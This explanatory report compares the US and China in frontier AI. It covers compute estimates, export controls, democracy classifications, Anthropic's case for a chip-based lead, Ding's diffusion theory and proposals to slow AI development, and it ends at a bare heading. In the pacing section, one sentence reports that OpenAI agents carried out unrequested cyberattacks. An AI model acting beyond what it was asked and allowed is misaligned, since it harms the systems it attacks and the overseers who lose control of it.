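# Which states are likely to lead frontier AI, and how democratic and authoritarian governments differ in their AI strategies

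## What leading in frontier AI means and who is in the contest

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. These models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Moonshot's Kimi, write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Companies in the United States and China make all of the strongest ones. Both governments treat leadership in AI as a matter of national power, and several others, from South Korea to the Gulf monarchies, want their own models or chips so that they do not depend entirely on either country.

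Much of the argument about this contest concerns political systems as well as technology. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and so has a commercial interest, wants democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as they can. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the AI-policy researcher Zilan Qian objects that hardly anyone who holds this view can say how large a lead would be enough. One reason is that people mean different things by a lead.

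### How a frontier model is made

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. In the first stage of training, the developer breaks text into short pieces, called tokens, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by the Stanford University institute HAI, leading models go through tens of trillions of tokens in runs that can last more than 100 days. In later stages, the developer trains the model on worked examples, people's ratings of its answers, and mathematics or programming problems whose results a computer can check.

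A rule of thumb gives the amount of calculation in the first stage. Each parameter takes part in roughly six arithmetic operations per token, so

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The largest published parameter counts have stayed at about a trillion for three years. An Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022, can theoretically perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so the developer would need around 35,000 of them for 100 days. These are round numbers for illustration. Many models use only some of their parameters on each token, which reduces the computation needed, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the figures needed for an exact calculation.

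This computing power is usually called compute. Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts measure it in H100-equivalents, with one unit being the power of one H100 chip. Stanford HAI put the world's stock at 17.1 million units, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. The run in the example would use about 0.2% of that. But a developer also needs chips for experiments before a big run and for running the finished model, called inference, which requires computation for every answer. A country short of chips may therefore be able to train a strong model but struggle to serve it to many people.

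Chips need electricity, and the power capacity of the world's AI data centres had reached 29.6 gigawatts, about what New York State draws at its peak. Chips also need data to process, and the supply of good human text is finite. According to one set of projections, developers will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Researchers can partly make up for a shortage of power or data. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, came close to Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, mainly because its makers chose and cleaned their data well.

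Competing in frontier AI takes money. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of data from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Neither China nor the United States has everything it needs at home. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

### Four senses of leading

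A state can lead in AI by having the best model, having the most compute, using AI most widely, or supplying other countries. In late 2026, no state leads in all four ways. The United States has the best model and the most compute, the United Arab Emirates has the largest share of people using AI, and China supplies the models that developers worldwide most often download and build on.

The best model is usually identified by a score that combines many tests. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, and the top Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Such an index ranks models well enough, but the size of a gap in points depends on which tests the firm includes, and it had changed them only weeks before.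 The American lead in compute depends less on how it is measured. Epoch AI traces 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 to the United States and about 10% to China.

Use is harder to measure. The most cited figures come from Microsoft, which sells AI services and has an interest in their spread. TechCentral.ie's *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption* reports Microsoft's finding that 73.3% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates, 64.3% in Singapore and 18.8% worldwide used AI in the second quarter of 2026. The United States ranked 21st, at 33.0%, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) measures adoption as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product at all during the period, so someone who used one once counts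 the same as someone who used one all day for work.

The estimate also starts from activity on Microsoft's own software, which the company then adjusts for other devices, and the result for China looks doubtful. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) gives Microsoft's figure for China in 2025 as 15.4%, or about 150 million of nearly a billion working-age people. Yet ByteDance's chatbot alone has about 380 million monthly users, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. (80,000 Hours is a careers charity concerned with AI risk, and the episode's host would accept slower development for the sake of safety.) The two numbers come from different dates, so fast growth may explain some of the difference, but it seems more likely that a method based on Windows computers misses much of what people in China do on their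 phones. Ranking countries by share of population also favours small, rich states, and China may well have more users than any other country.

China leads in supplying models that anyone can download. Alibaba's Qwen family passed a billion downloads on Hugging Face, the main public library of models, by March 2026, and Technically's *whats going on with open weight models* cites a finding that about 70% of new models adapted from existing ones since late 2023 had Qwen as their base. The share of adapted models is better evidence of use than the download count, since one developer's automated system can download the same file thousands of times. Demand also reflects politics. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) found that the Chinese company DeepSeek was strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, and was growing in Africa. The United States leads in supplying hardware.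 Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Chinese developers depend on them too.

How much the last two senses of leading matter depends on what one is worried about. Qian argues that most signs of Chinese strength outside model capability have little bearing on who reaches the next level of capability first, and that people who don't separate the two conclude that China is winning even though it trails on every general test. That argument is sound for judging who will get there first, but someone who cares about whose technology a hospital in Nairobi will run on, or which economy gains most, has good reason to look at use and supply instead.

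### Who builds the strongest models, and how states act on them

In early September, the top seven developers in the Artificial Analysis (2026) ranking were Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. Five are American and two, Moonshot and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), are Chinese. By late November, Google's models had also moved ahead of Moonshot's. By most estimates, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly half a year.

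*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of Chinese firms that take turns in the lead. Some of the Chinese firms, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, are very large companies with other businesses to fund them, while others, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, are start-ups. Most Chinese developers release their best work as open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. The leading American companies mostly keep their models' parameters private and sell access.

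Competitors can still copy some of a private model's ability from its answers. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same ability from scratch. American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this on a large scale, and several of the Chinese companies deny that their progress depends on it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes distillation from other ways a follower benefits, such as using published research, adopting techniques the leader has already shown to work, and buying the same training materials later at a lower price.

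No third country comes close to the United States and China. Of the 95 models that Epoch AI judged notable in 2025, American institutions contributed to 50, Chinese ones to 30 and South Korean ones to five, while Britain, France and Canada had one each. "Notable" is a generous standard, which a model can meet through heavy citation or historical interest, so these counts, if anything, overstate the standing of the lower-ranked countries.

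Companies made 87 of those 95 models on their own, and universities made one. No ministry in Washington or Beijing trains a frontier model that competes with them in public. States act on the companies instead, and they have several ways of doing so:

- **Money.** A government can invest in a developer, lend to it, cut its taxes or build the power lines that its data centres need.
- **Procurement.** Ministries and armed forces are large customers, and they can attach conditions to what they buy.
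- **Chip access.** The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. It has lately tightened the rules for data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese firms, and Tom's Hardware relays a Reuters report that Zhipu delayed its releases as a result.
- **Visas.** Immigration rules help decide where researchers work. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, by Stanford HAI's count, though visas are only one possible cause.
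- **Content rules.** Chinese law requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", an official list, so a company has to shape its model's answers before it can offer them to the public.

Chip access differs from the other factors because a government can use it to hold back another country's companies as easily as to help its own.

### Which states count as democracies

An autocracy, or authoritarian state, is a state whose rulers the public cannot remove in free elections. To classify countries consistently, researchers mostly use data from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses these data to place every country in one of four classes as of the end of 2025.

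| Class | Test | States |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair elections, plus courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, and equality before the law | Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany, France, Netherlands |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with adequate freedom of expression and association | United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Israel |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections take place, but they or the freedoms around them fall short | Russia, Iran, India, Singapore |
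| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | China, North Korea, United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar |

The United States lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025, after holding it for more than 50 years. On V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, it fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in a single year and now ranks 51st of 179 countries. V-Dem's steering committee notes that the drop was about three times as large as the next largest in any country. Nord and colleagues attribute it to a rapid concentration of power in the presidency, with the sharpest loss in Congress's ability to check the executive. Their measures of elections held steady.

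Freedom House, a pro-democracy group in Washington that scores political rights and civil liberties out of 100, uses a milder label but reports the same trend. It still rates the United States "free", but the country's score of 81 is its lowest since the group adopted the scale in 2002, Digital Journal reported. China scores 9 and Russia 12, according to IntelliNews' *Democracy fading as autocractic rulers gain ground*, and both are rated "not free".

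These ratings rest on expert judgement, and countries near a boundary could fall on either side of it. Nord and colleagues mark the United States, Britain and Canada as possibly liberal democracies, France as possibly only an electoral democracy, and Iran as possibly a closed autocracy. No plausible error would move the United States, China or North Korea across the line between democracy and autocracy. But the classes are broad. Singapore is in the same class as Iran, and the United Arab Emirates, where nearly three in four working-age people use AI, is in the same class as North Korea.

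## The case that the United States and its allies stay ahead

People who expect the United States and its allies to stay ahead mostly base their case on chips. Anthropic makes the fullest version of this argument in *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026. Anthropic argues that democracies control the supply of advanced chips and that chips matter more than any other input. It thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028 if it stopped Chinese firms from getting around its restrictions.

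Anthropic stands to gain from most of what it recommends. It competes with the Chinese developers whose supply of chips it wants to cut, and it sells the kind of American AI that it wants Washington to promote abroad. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was also preparing to go public and talking of a $30 trillion market. However, blocking distillation may cost the company 5–7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, though the policy also hinders its cheapest competitors.

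### From chips to a lasting lead

Anthropic bases its argument on scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably when trained with more compute and data. The company says most past gains came from using more compute. It grants that China has excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but argues that these help little without enough chips.

A small calculation shows how an advantage in chips becomes an advantage in time. Developers have multiplied the compute in frontier training runs by about 4.2 a year since 2018, according to McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. A follower with a fixed fraction of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present scale after a delay of

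years = ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(4.2).

The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, which implies a lead of 1.9 years. The real lead should be shorter, because developers also learn each year to get more out of the same chips. ChinaTalk reports that the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated a lead of about 13 months based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. Both figures fall within Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months, though Anthropic doesn't explain how it derived that range. Because the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, each doubling of the American advantage in chips adds only about three months on the 13-month estimate.

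Nearly all the companies that make advanced chips possible are in democracies. Nvidia and AMD design the chips in the United States, TSMC fabricates them in Taiwan, and South Korean and American firms supply their high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and China cannot buy them. McGuire argues that such restrictions have left SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, with a manufacturing process that Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. Huawei cannot make enough chips to compensate for their lower quality. Even on generous assumptions, McGuire estimates its 2026 output at about 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. Anthropic gives the same figure, but apparently from the same analysis, so it is not independent confirmation.

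McGuire rates China as equal or superior in everything else, including research talent, data and electricity. On this account, the American lead depends entirely on chips, which Washington can decide to let China buy. In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would allow exports to China of Nvidia's H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the best chip Nvidia could previously sell there. McGuire estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029.

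Anthropic argues that the side with more compute should also make more discoveries, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. This is its reply to observers who expect a shortage of chips to make Chinese researchers more inventive. The argument is a good one about discovery, but keeping a discovery from rivals is harder. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that also expects America to win, thinks companies pick up each other's methods from papers, hired staff and the models themselves so quickly that neither country can gain much of a lead in algorithms. If so, a compute lead compounds less than Anthropic supposes.

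The last step in Anthropic's argument is about AI that helps build AI. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If a better model speeds up work on its successor, the country with the best model improves faster and a small lead grows. Chips would probably matter even more then. In the AI Futures Project's model, a company's progress speeds up only 25-fold when it gains 1,000 times as many researchers, all of them AIs as good as the best humans, but no extra chips to test their ideas.

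The group concludes from this that a Chinese advantage in talent of two to four times would make little difference, but that doesn't follow. If speed rises as a fixed power of the number of researchers (1,000 to the power 0.47 is about 25), four times the talent would make progress nearly twice as fast. The group's better reason for doubting that China will pull ahead on talent is that American companies recruit worldwide.

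This reasoning predicts a bigger gap than the roughly six months that most analysts find. Anthropic attributes the difference to two workarounds. Chinese developers smuggle restricted chips or rent them in other countries, and they distil American models, which the Institute for Progress estimates recovers about half of the 13 months. The claim of a 12-to-24-month lead depends on whether these workarounds explain the shortfall, whether governments can stop them, and how fast China's own chipmaking will grow. A lead that long is an ambitious target. In March 2025 the Washington think tank CSIS considered it unrealistic to expect a lead of more than a year or two, Lim (2025) reported in *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S*.

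Some of the best evidence for the argument comes from Chinese executives. At a conference in January, Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Others there named limited compute and export controls as their main obstacles. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, thought China could catch up in that time. Executives who would like to buy American chips have some reason to stress the shortage, but they also have reason to sound confident to investors.

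### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic expects that by 2028 AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center", able to transform whole industries. It describes two ways the AI race could stand by then and says the outcome depends on what the US government does now.

In the first scenario, the United States stops chip smuggling, cuts off China's access to rented chips and suppresses distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China does not match a 2028 breakthrough until 2029 or 2030. In the meantime, American companies and agencies use the new models to fix weaknesses in their software before Chinese hackers can exploit them. Chinese firms sell AI to few countries beyond a small group of autocracies. The lead attracts allies and researchers, who extend it, and it gives Washington leverage over Beijing on trade and AI safety.

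In the second scenario, the United States leaves the gaps in its export controls open or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, but China gains more from AI because it adopts it faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres in poorer countries. They can export Chinese chips because American chips, whether licensed, smuggled or rented, help meet demand in China. Chinese military hackers gain further access to critical systems in most countries.

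The gap between American and Chinese models in the second scenario is about the same as it is today. Anthropic warns in its introduction that China might overtake the United States, but in the scenario the United States is still slightly ahead and loses much of the benefit anyway. So although Anthropic emphasizes having the best model, it accepts that a country with a slightly worse one could win by using AI more widely.

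In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter on Chinese AI, accuses Anthropic of holding unquestioned beliefs and ignoring contrary evidence. The charge seems too harsh on the subject of chips, since Anthropic cites production figures and answers objections. It is fairer when applied to the claim that the political system in which the best AI appears will shape the rules for everyone, which Anthropic asserts with little support.

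### How an earlier forecast has fared

The AI Futures Project made a similar case in *Why America Wins*, an article based on chip estimates for 2024. Enough time has passed to check several of its assumptions.

| Assumption | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The United States has about 75% of advanced AI chips and China 15%, with little change through 2027 | Epoch AI traces 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 to the United States and about 10% to China |
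| Chinese models trail by three to six months through 2028 | The gap has averaged seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI |
| From 2026, China pools two-thirds of its compute in one national project | Large firms and start-ups still build separate models, as 80,000 Hours describes |
| The United States goes on enforcing its chip controls poorly | Washington approved H200 sales in December 2025, but has since tightened its rules on rented chips |

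The forecast was accurate on chips and fairly accurate on the gap, but the reasoning that connected them has held up less well. The group expected a fivefold American advantage in chips to produce only a small lead, because China would concentrate 10% of the world's compute in one project while the top American company had 15–20%. There is no public sign that China has done this, and its leading developers are at a disadvantage of about 16 to one, yet the gap is only slightly wider than forecast. Something else must be keeping Chinese models close, and copying from American models is the obvious candidate.

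The forecast depends even more on timing, which is still uncertain. The group expected AI to begin rapidly improving itself in 2027 or 2028, before China could make enough good chips of its own. The group agrees that China will be in a strong position if this self-improvement begins only in the 2030s, with plentiful electricity and perhaps a chip industry that no longer needs foreign suppliers.

### Why its holders want a lead

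Advocates of a democratic lead fear what an autocracy could do with the best AI. Rulers have always needed many people to watch, arrest and fight for them, which has limited repression. Anthropic thinks AI could remove that limit. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by its CEO, Dario Amodei, lists four dangerous tools: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI advisers on strategy. Amodei accepts their use against foreign autocracies but rules out mass surveillance and propaganda at home, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

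This argument is about unchecked power, so it favours an American lead only as long as institutions restrain the American government. V-Dem found that those restraints weakened sharply in 2025, which weakens the argument, though the difference between the United States and China remains very large.

The military reason is more immediate. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws. The company also worries that a close race would push AI firms to release models without proper testing and make governments hesitant to regulate.

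### How far a lead lets democracies slow down

By September, Amodei wanted the industry to use some of its lead to slow AI progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. It argues that an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, but that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pass them. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump, who also wants America to stay ahead, opposes any slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins".

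Amodei's second essay, in November, proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) also reported that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, and 90 days is less than half. Amodei's own rule would allow a single delay of either length, but a wait before every new generation could use up the lead after a few models.

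That calculation assumes that Chinese companies would keep up their current pace on their own. ChinaTalk doubts this because so much of their progress builds on American work. If American companies held each new model back for six months of testing, Chinese developers would also wait six months longer for new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Rules that use up some compute would also barely reduce the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that current safety proposals would reduce the American advantage by 1–2%, or about three days at most on the 13-month estimate. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also thinks the lead leaves more room for such measures than Amodei allows.

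Stopping Chinese developers from learning from American models through distillation should increase the American lead. But it would also mean that a pause in America does less to slow China, which is a drawback for anyone who also wants a slowdown.

Qian's objection about the size of the lead matters most here, because Amodei's goal of a lead "as large as possible" gives a government no criterion for when it may slow down. The goal can even discourage slowing down, Qian notes, because one way to widen the lead is to use AI to speed up AI research, the process that Amodei wants to restrain.

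Judging by Amodei's figures, taking an extra year or two for safety would require a lead of 12 to 24 months, which Anthropic thinks the United States can get. But a country that slows down by its whole lead ends up in the neck-and-neck race that Anthropic most wants to avoid. To slow down for a year and still have an advantage for deterrence and bargaining, the United States would need to start more than a year ahead.

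## The case that China catches up or wins by using AI more widely

People who expect China to do well in AI make two independent arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is that Chinese developers will catch up with American ones despite having fewer chips. The second is that the country that uses AI across its economy will gain more than the country that develops the best model.

### Drawing level with fewer chips

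Chinese developers have worked hard to get more out of each chip. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, described their methods to a US House committee in April. Many Chinese models use a mixture-of-experts design, which runs only a few parts of the model on each token. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token, according to *China's Open-Weight Takeover* (2026), an article for AI investors by the venture capital firm Wing VC. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters used per token, so V4-Pro needs about 3% of the computation that a model using all its parameters would need. The real saving is smaller, because a model that used all 1.6 trillion would also be more capable.

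DeepSeek also developed a form of sparse attention, which reduces the computation needed for long texts. An ordinary model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the comparisons. With sparse attention, the model compares each token with only a selection of the earlier ones. Another method, quantization, saves memory by storing parameters less precisely. A trillion parameters take up about two terabytes at 16 bits each, and half a terabyte at the four bits that Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking. Quantization is especially useful in China, which is short of high-bandwidth memory, though storing parameters too imprecisely makes a model less capable.

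Chan thinks distillation cannot fully explain Chinese progress, because it improves a model only up to a point and because American researchers recognise real innovations in Chinese papers. That seems right, and these innovations help to explain how Chinese companies stay close with about a sixteenth of the compute. They are a weaker reason to expect Chinese companies to catch up, because those companies publish many of their methods and American companies can apply the same methods to far more chips. More efficient methods would let Chinese companies overtake only if American companies could not copy them or gained less from them.

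The longer-term case depends on China's many engineers, its cheap electricity and above all its chip industry. Chan argues that export controls have slowed Chinese AI for now but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the medium and long term, because they push developers to work with Huawei and other local suppliers. Chinese chips made up 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held at least 90% before 2023. But part of that change reflects Washington's ban on Nvidia's best products, and a bigger share of a restricted market need not mean much more computing power. Practitioners at this year's World AI Conference in Shanghai put Huawei's chips roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Chinese companies still train their most advanced models largely on foreign chips, accessed through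 partners abroad.

So China's chance of catching up depends on how soon its own chips improve. Few people in its industry seem to expect that to happen quickly. Liu reported in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* that Justin Lin of Alibaba thought even a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years was very optimistic.

### Ding's theory of diffusion

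The second argument is based on a theory by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes the ChinAI newsletter. Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses in almost every industry. They make a whole economy more productive only after firms in many industries have learned to use them. In a South China Morning Post interview reproduced in *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding says he expects this process to take decades for AI and calls it a "diffusion marathon".

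Inventions cross borders over long periods. Ding (2023), in *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, cites an estimate that 93% of productivity gains in rich countries come from knowledge that originated abroad. Inventing a technology first therefore matters less than how fast a country can spread it. The speed of that spread depends on fairly ordinary strengths, such as a broad supply of competent engineers and close links between universities and firms.

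Ding uses the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1970 as a warning in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024). The Soviet Union launched the first satellite and produced about twice as many science doctorates as the United States. By 1970 it spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country. Many American scholars and officials took it for a rising technological giant. Yet a comparison of several countries across nine fields of technology ranked it first at pioneering innovations and last at adopting them, and by the 1970s its productivity growth had slowed.

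The Soviet case fits the theory but doesn't prove that poor diffusion caused the slowdown. Soviet factories faced little competition and worked to a plan, which could explain both the slow adoption and the poor growth. Chinese firms compete fiercely, so the comparison with China is loose.

Even so, Ding found a similar weakness in China. He divided the indicators in the World Intellectual Property Organization's 2020 Global Innovation Index into those that reflect innovation and those that reflect diffusion. China's average rank on innovation was 13.8, close to the American 11.9, but on diffusion it was 47.2, against 26.9 for the United States. Chinese businesses had been slow to take up cloud computing, industrial robots and factory software, though Ding regards mobile payments and high-speed rail as exceptions. Only 29 Chinese universities had at least one researcher who had published at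 a leading AI conference, compared with 159 in the United States.

On Ding's evidence, his theory favours the United States, although the popular version of the argument borrows the theory and assumes that China spreads technology well. But that evidence mostly dates from 2017 to 2021, before chatbots, and it depends on how Ding sorted the indicators. The university count is also crude, because a college with one published researcher counts the same as one with a hundred.

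Ding applies the theory to long-run economic growth and accepts that being first may matter more for military power, prestige and control of supply chains. The theory therefore doesn't resolve Anthropic's worry about hacking, because a government could use a model like Mythos to attack other countries' software within weeks, long before any economy had reorganised itself around AI.

AI may also spread faster than electricity did. A model that can write and install software could do some of the work firms would otherwise need engineers to do, so a shortage of engineers might hold a country back less than in Ding's earlier cases. But AI has shown little sign of a rapid economic effect yet. In May, JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) found that the productivity gains needed to justify American investment in AI had not appeared across the economy.

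### Several races at once

Chan applies a similar idea to Chinese policy. He told the committee that policymakers in Beijing care less about artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, than about using AI in factories, hospitals and public services. A national plan called AI Plus aims to promote such uses. Chan says China is competing to make models efficient, to get people to adopt them and to build them into physical machines. He grants that the United States would have a decisive advantage if only compute and general intelligence counted, but he expects the country that best turns AI into broad economic and social gains to win eventually.

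JPMorganChase, whose Center for Geopolitics writes for the bank's corporate clients, says the United States is betting that the best models will bring a lasting advantage, while China is betting on cheap models that many people use. According to the bank, a model that is 90% as capable but much cheaper will beat a better one in most applications, and each new user supplies data that helps improve the cheaper model.

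The claim about price is plausible for something like customer service, where a slightly worse answer usually does little harm. It is much less plausible for finding flaws in a bank's software, because an attacker with a better model could find the ones the cheaper model missed. The claim about data holds only when the developer runs the model itself, as ByteDance does with its chatbot Doubao. A company that downloads Alibaba's Qwen and runs it on its own computers doesn't have to send any data back to Alibaba.

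China's advantage is most plausible in physical machines. Its makers of electric cars, phones and batteries share many suppliers with the robot industry. The Chinese company Unitree says it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and the carmakers Xiaomi and NIO are testing humanoids on their assembly lines. However, Chan ranks the American companies Waymo and Tesla first in self-driving cars and says that American firms make the best models for controlling robots, though they may struggle to match Chinese production. The number of robots built is also poor evidence of diffusion, because it doesn't measure how much useful work the robots do.

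China also cannot avoid its chip shortage by focusing on wider use of AI, because even efficient models need many chips to serve hundreds of millions of regular users.

### How widely people use Chinese AI

Developers use OpenRouter to send requests to many companies' models. Chinese models' share of the tokens passing through the service rose from about 2% in late 2024 to about 61% in May 2026, or 56% on a narrower count, according to Wing VC. DeepSeek alone had a larger share than any American company.

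OpenRouter covers only a small part of the market. As Wing VC acknowledges, far more traffic goes directly to services such as ChatGPT and Doubao. Developers who use a router can easily switch to a cheaper model, so they probably care more about price than most. But the figures also exclude people who run downloaded Chinese models on their own machines.

Token counts are also a poor measure of value. On Vercel, an American platform for building web applications, DeepSeek handled about 17% of tokens in May but earned about 1% of the revenue, so its tokens cost, on average, roughly a twentieth as much as its competitors'. Customers may be getting a bargain, or they may be giving DeepSeek the simple work and paying more for models that can do the rest.

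Estimates of how many models are adapted from Chinese ones vary. Wing VC puts Qwen's share of new adapted models on Hugging Face at roughly 40%, while Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* gives about 70% for all Chinese models together, so the 70% that Technically cited for Qwen alone looks too high. On any of these estimates, Chinese models are influential, including among American allies. Rakuten built Japan's largest model, with some government funding, on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's flagship model is an adaptation of Qwen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

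On Ding's theory, though, much of this use benefits other countries. Chan notes that Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen for customer service. The resulting savings go to an American company. Foreign use of Chinese models may give Beijing influence over technical standards, as JPMorganChase argues, but it isn't evidence that AI is spreading through China's own economy.

China Innovation Watch's *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026) puts the number of generative AI users in China at 602 million in December 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. That is about four times Microsoft's estimate for 2025, which makes it more likely that Microsoft missed much of the country's use. The newsletter puts the rate of use at 42.8% in China and 54.6% in the United States. The Chinese rate is a share of the whole population, including small children, so the real gap is smaller if the American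 survey covered only adults, as such surveys often do. China has about three times as many users as the United States.

User counts give little evidence of what people do with AI, as ThePrint's *China's AI Push has scale. But substance?* argues about an earlier Chinese total. The Wire China also reported in early 2026 that some of the growth came from companies offering consumers cash to try their chatbots.

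Use by industry would be better evidence for Ding's theory. China Innovation Watch reports that the share of Chinese industry using AI rose from 9.6% to 47.5% in one year, a figure that the market research firm IDC produced and China's planning agency cited. Firms can hardly have reorganised their production that quickly, and the number probably includes many that use AI for a single task. It therefore probably doesn't mean that nearly half of Chinese industry now depends on AI, which would make Ding's finding badly out of date. Harvard D3, summarising research on China's strategy, reports that firms have deployed AI mostly in Beijing and Shanghai. JPMorganChase mentions two Chinese rulings against laying off workers because of AI, which could limit how much employers save by adopting it.

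### Qian's reply and the argument about data

Qian argues that many claims about Chinese strength mistake an ambition for an achievement, a resource for a usable capability, or an example for the whole picture. The AI Plus plan, for instance, is an ambition, and electricity is a resource that does little for AI without chips. This is a good reply to much of the case that China is catching up. It is weaker against the OpenRouter figures, which are incomplete but record actual use on a large scale.

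Qian also rejects the common belief that China's surveillance system and large online population give it better data for training AI. Chinese-language material makes up only about 1.1% of web content. Large Chinese platforms such as WeChat block outside companies from collecting their data, and Chinese companies have little reason to share data with one another. Developers in both countries therefore first train their models on much the same data, mostly from the Western internet.

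Recent gains have also come increasingly from the later stages of training, which need specialised material such as expert examples and practice tasks. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that these stages will use 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024, while the first stage's share falls from 67% to 7%. Total compute is growing fast, so the companies may still be using as much on the first stage as before. But a large store of ordinary text or surveillance footage cannot replace specialised material, and the Chinese industry that produces such material is at a very early stage.

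Robots may be an exception, because developers cannot get most of the data they need from the web. Chan reports that local governments in China have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to record training data. If this works, China could gain a data advantage in robotics that it lacks in language models.

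## How far Chinese models trail American ones

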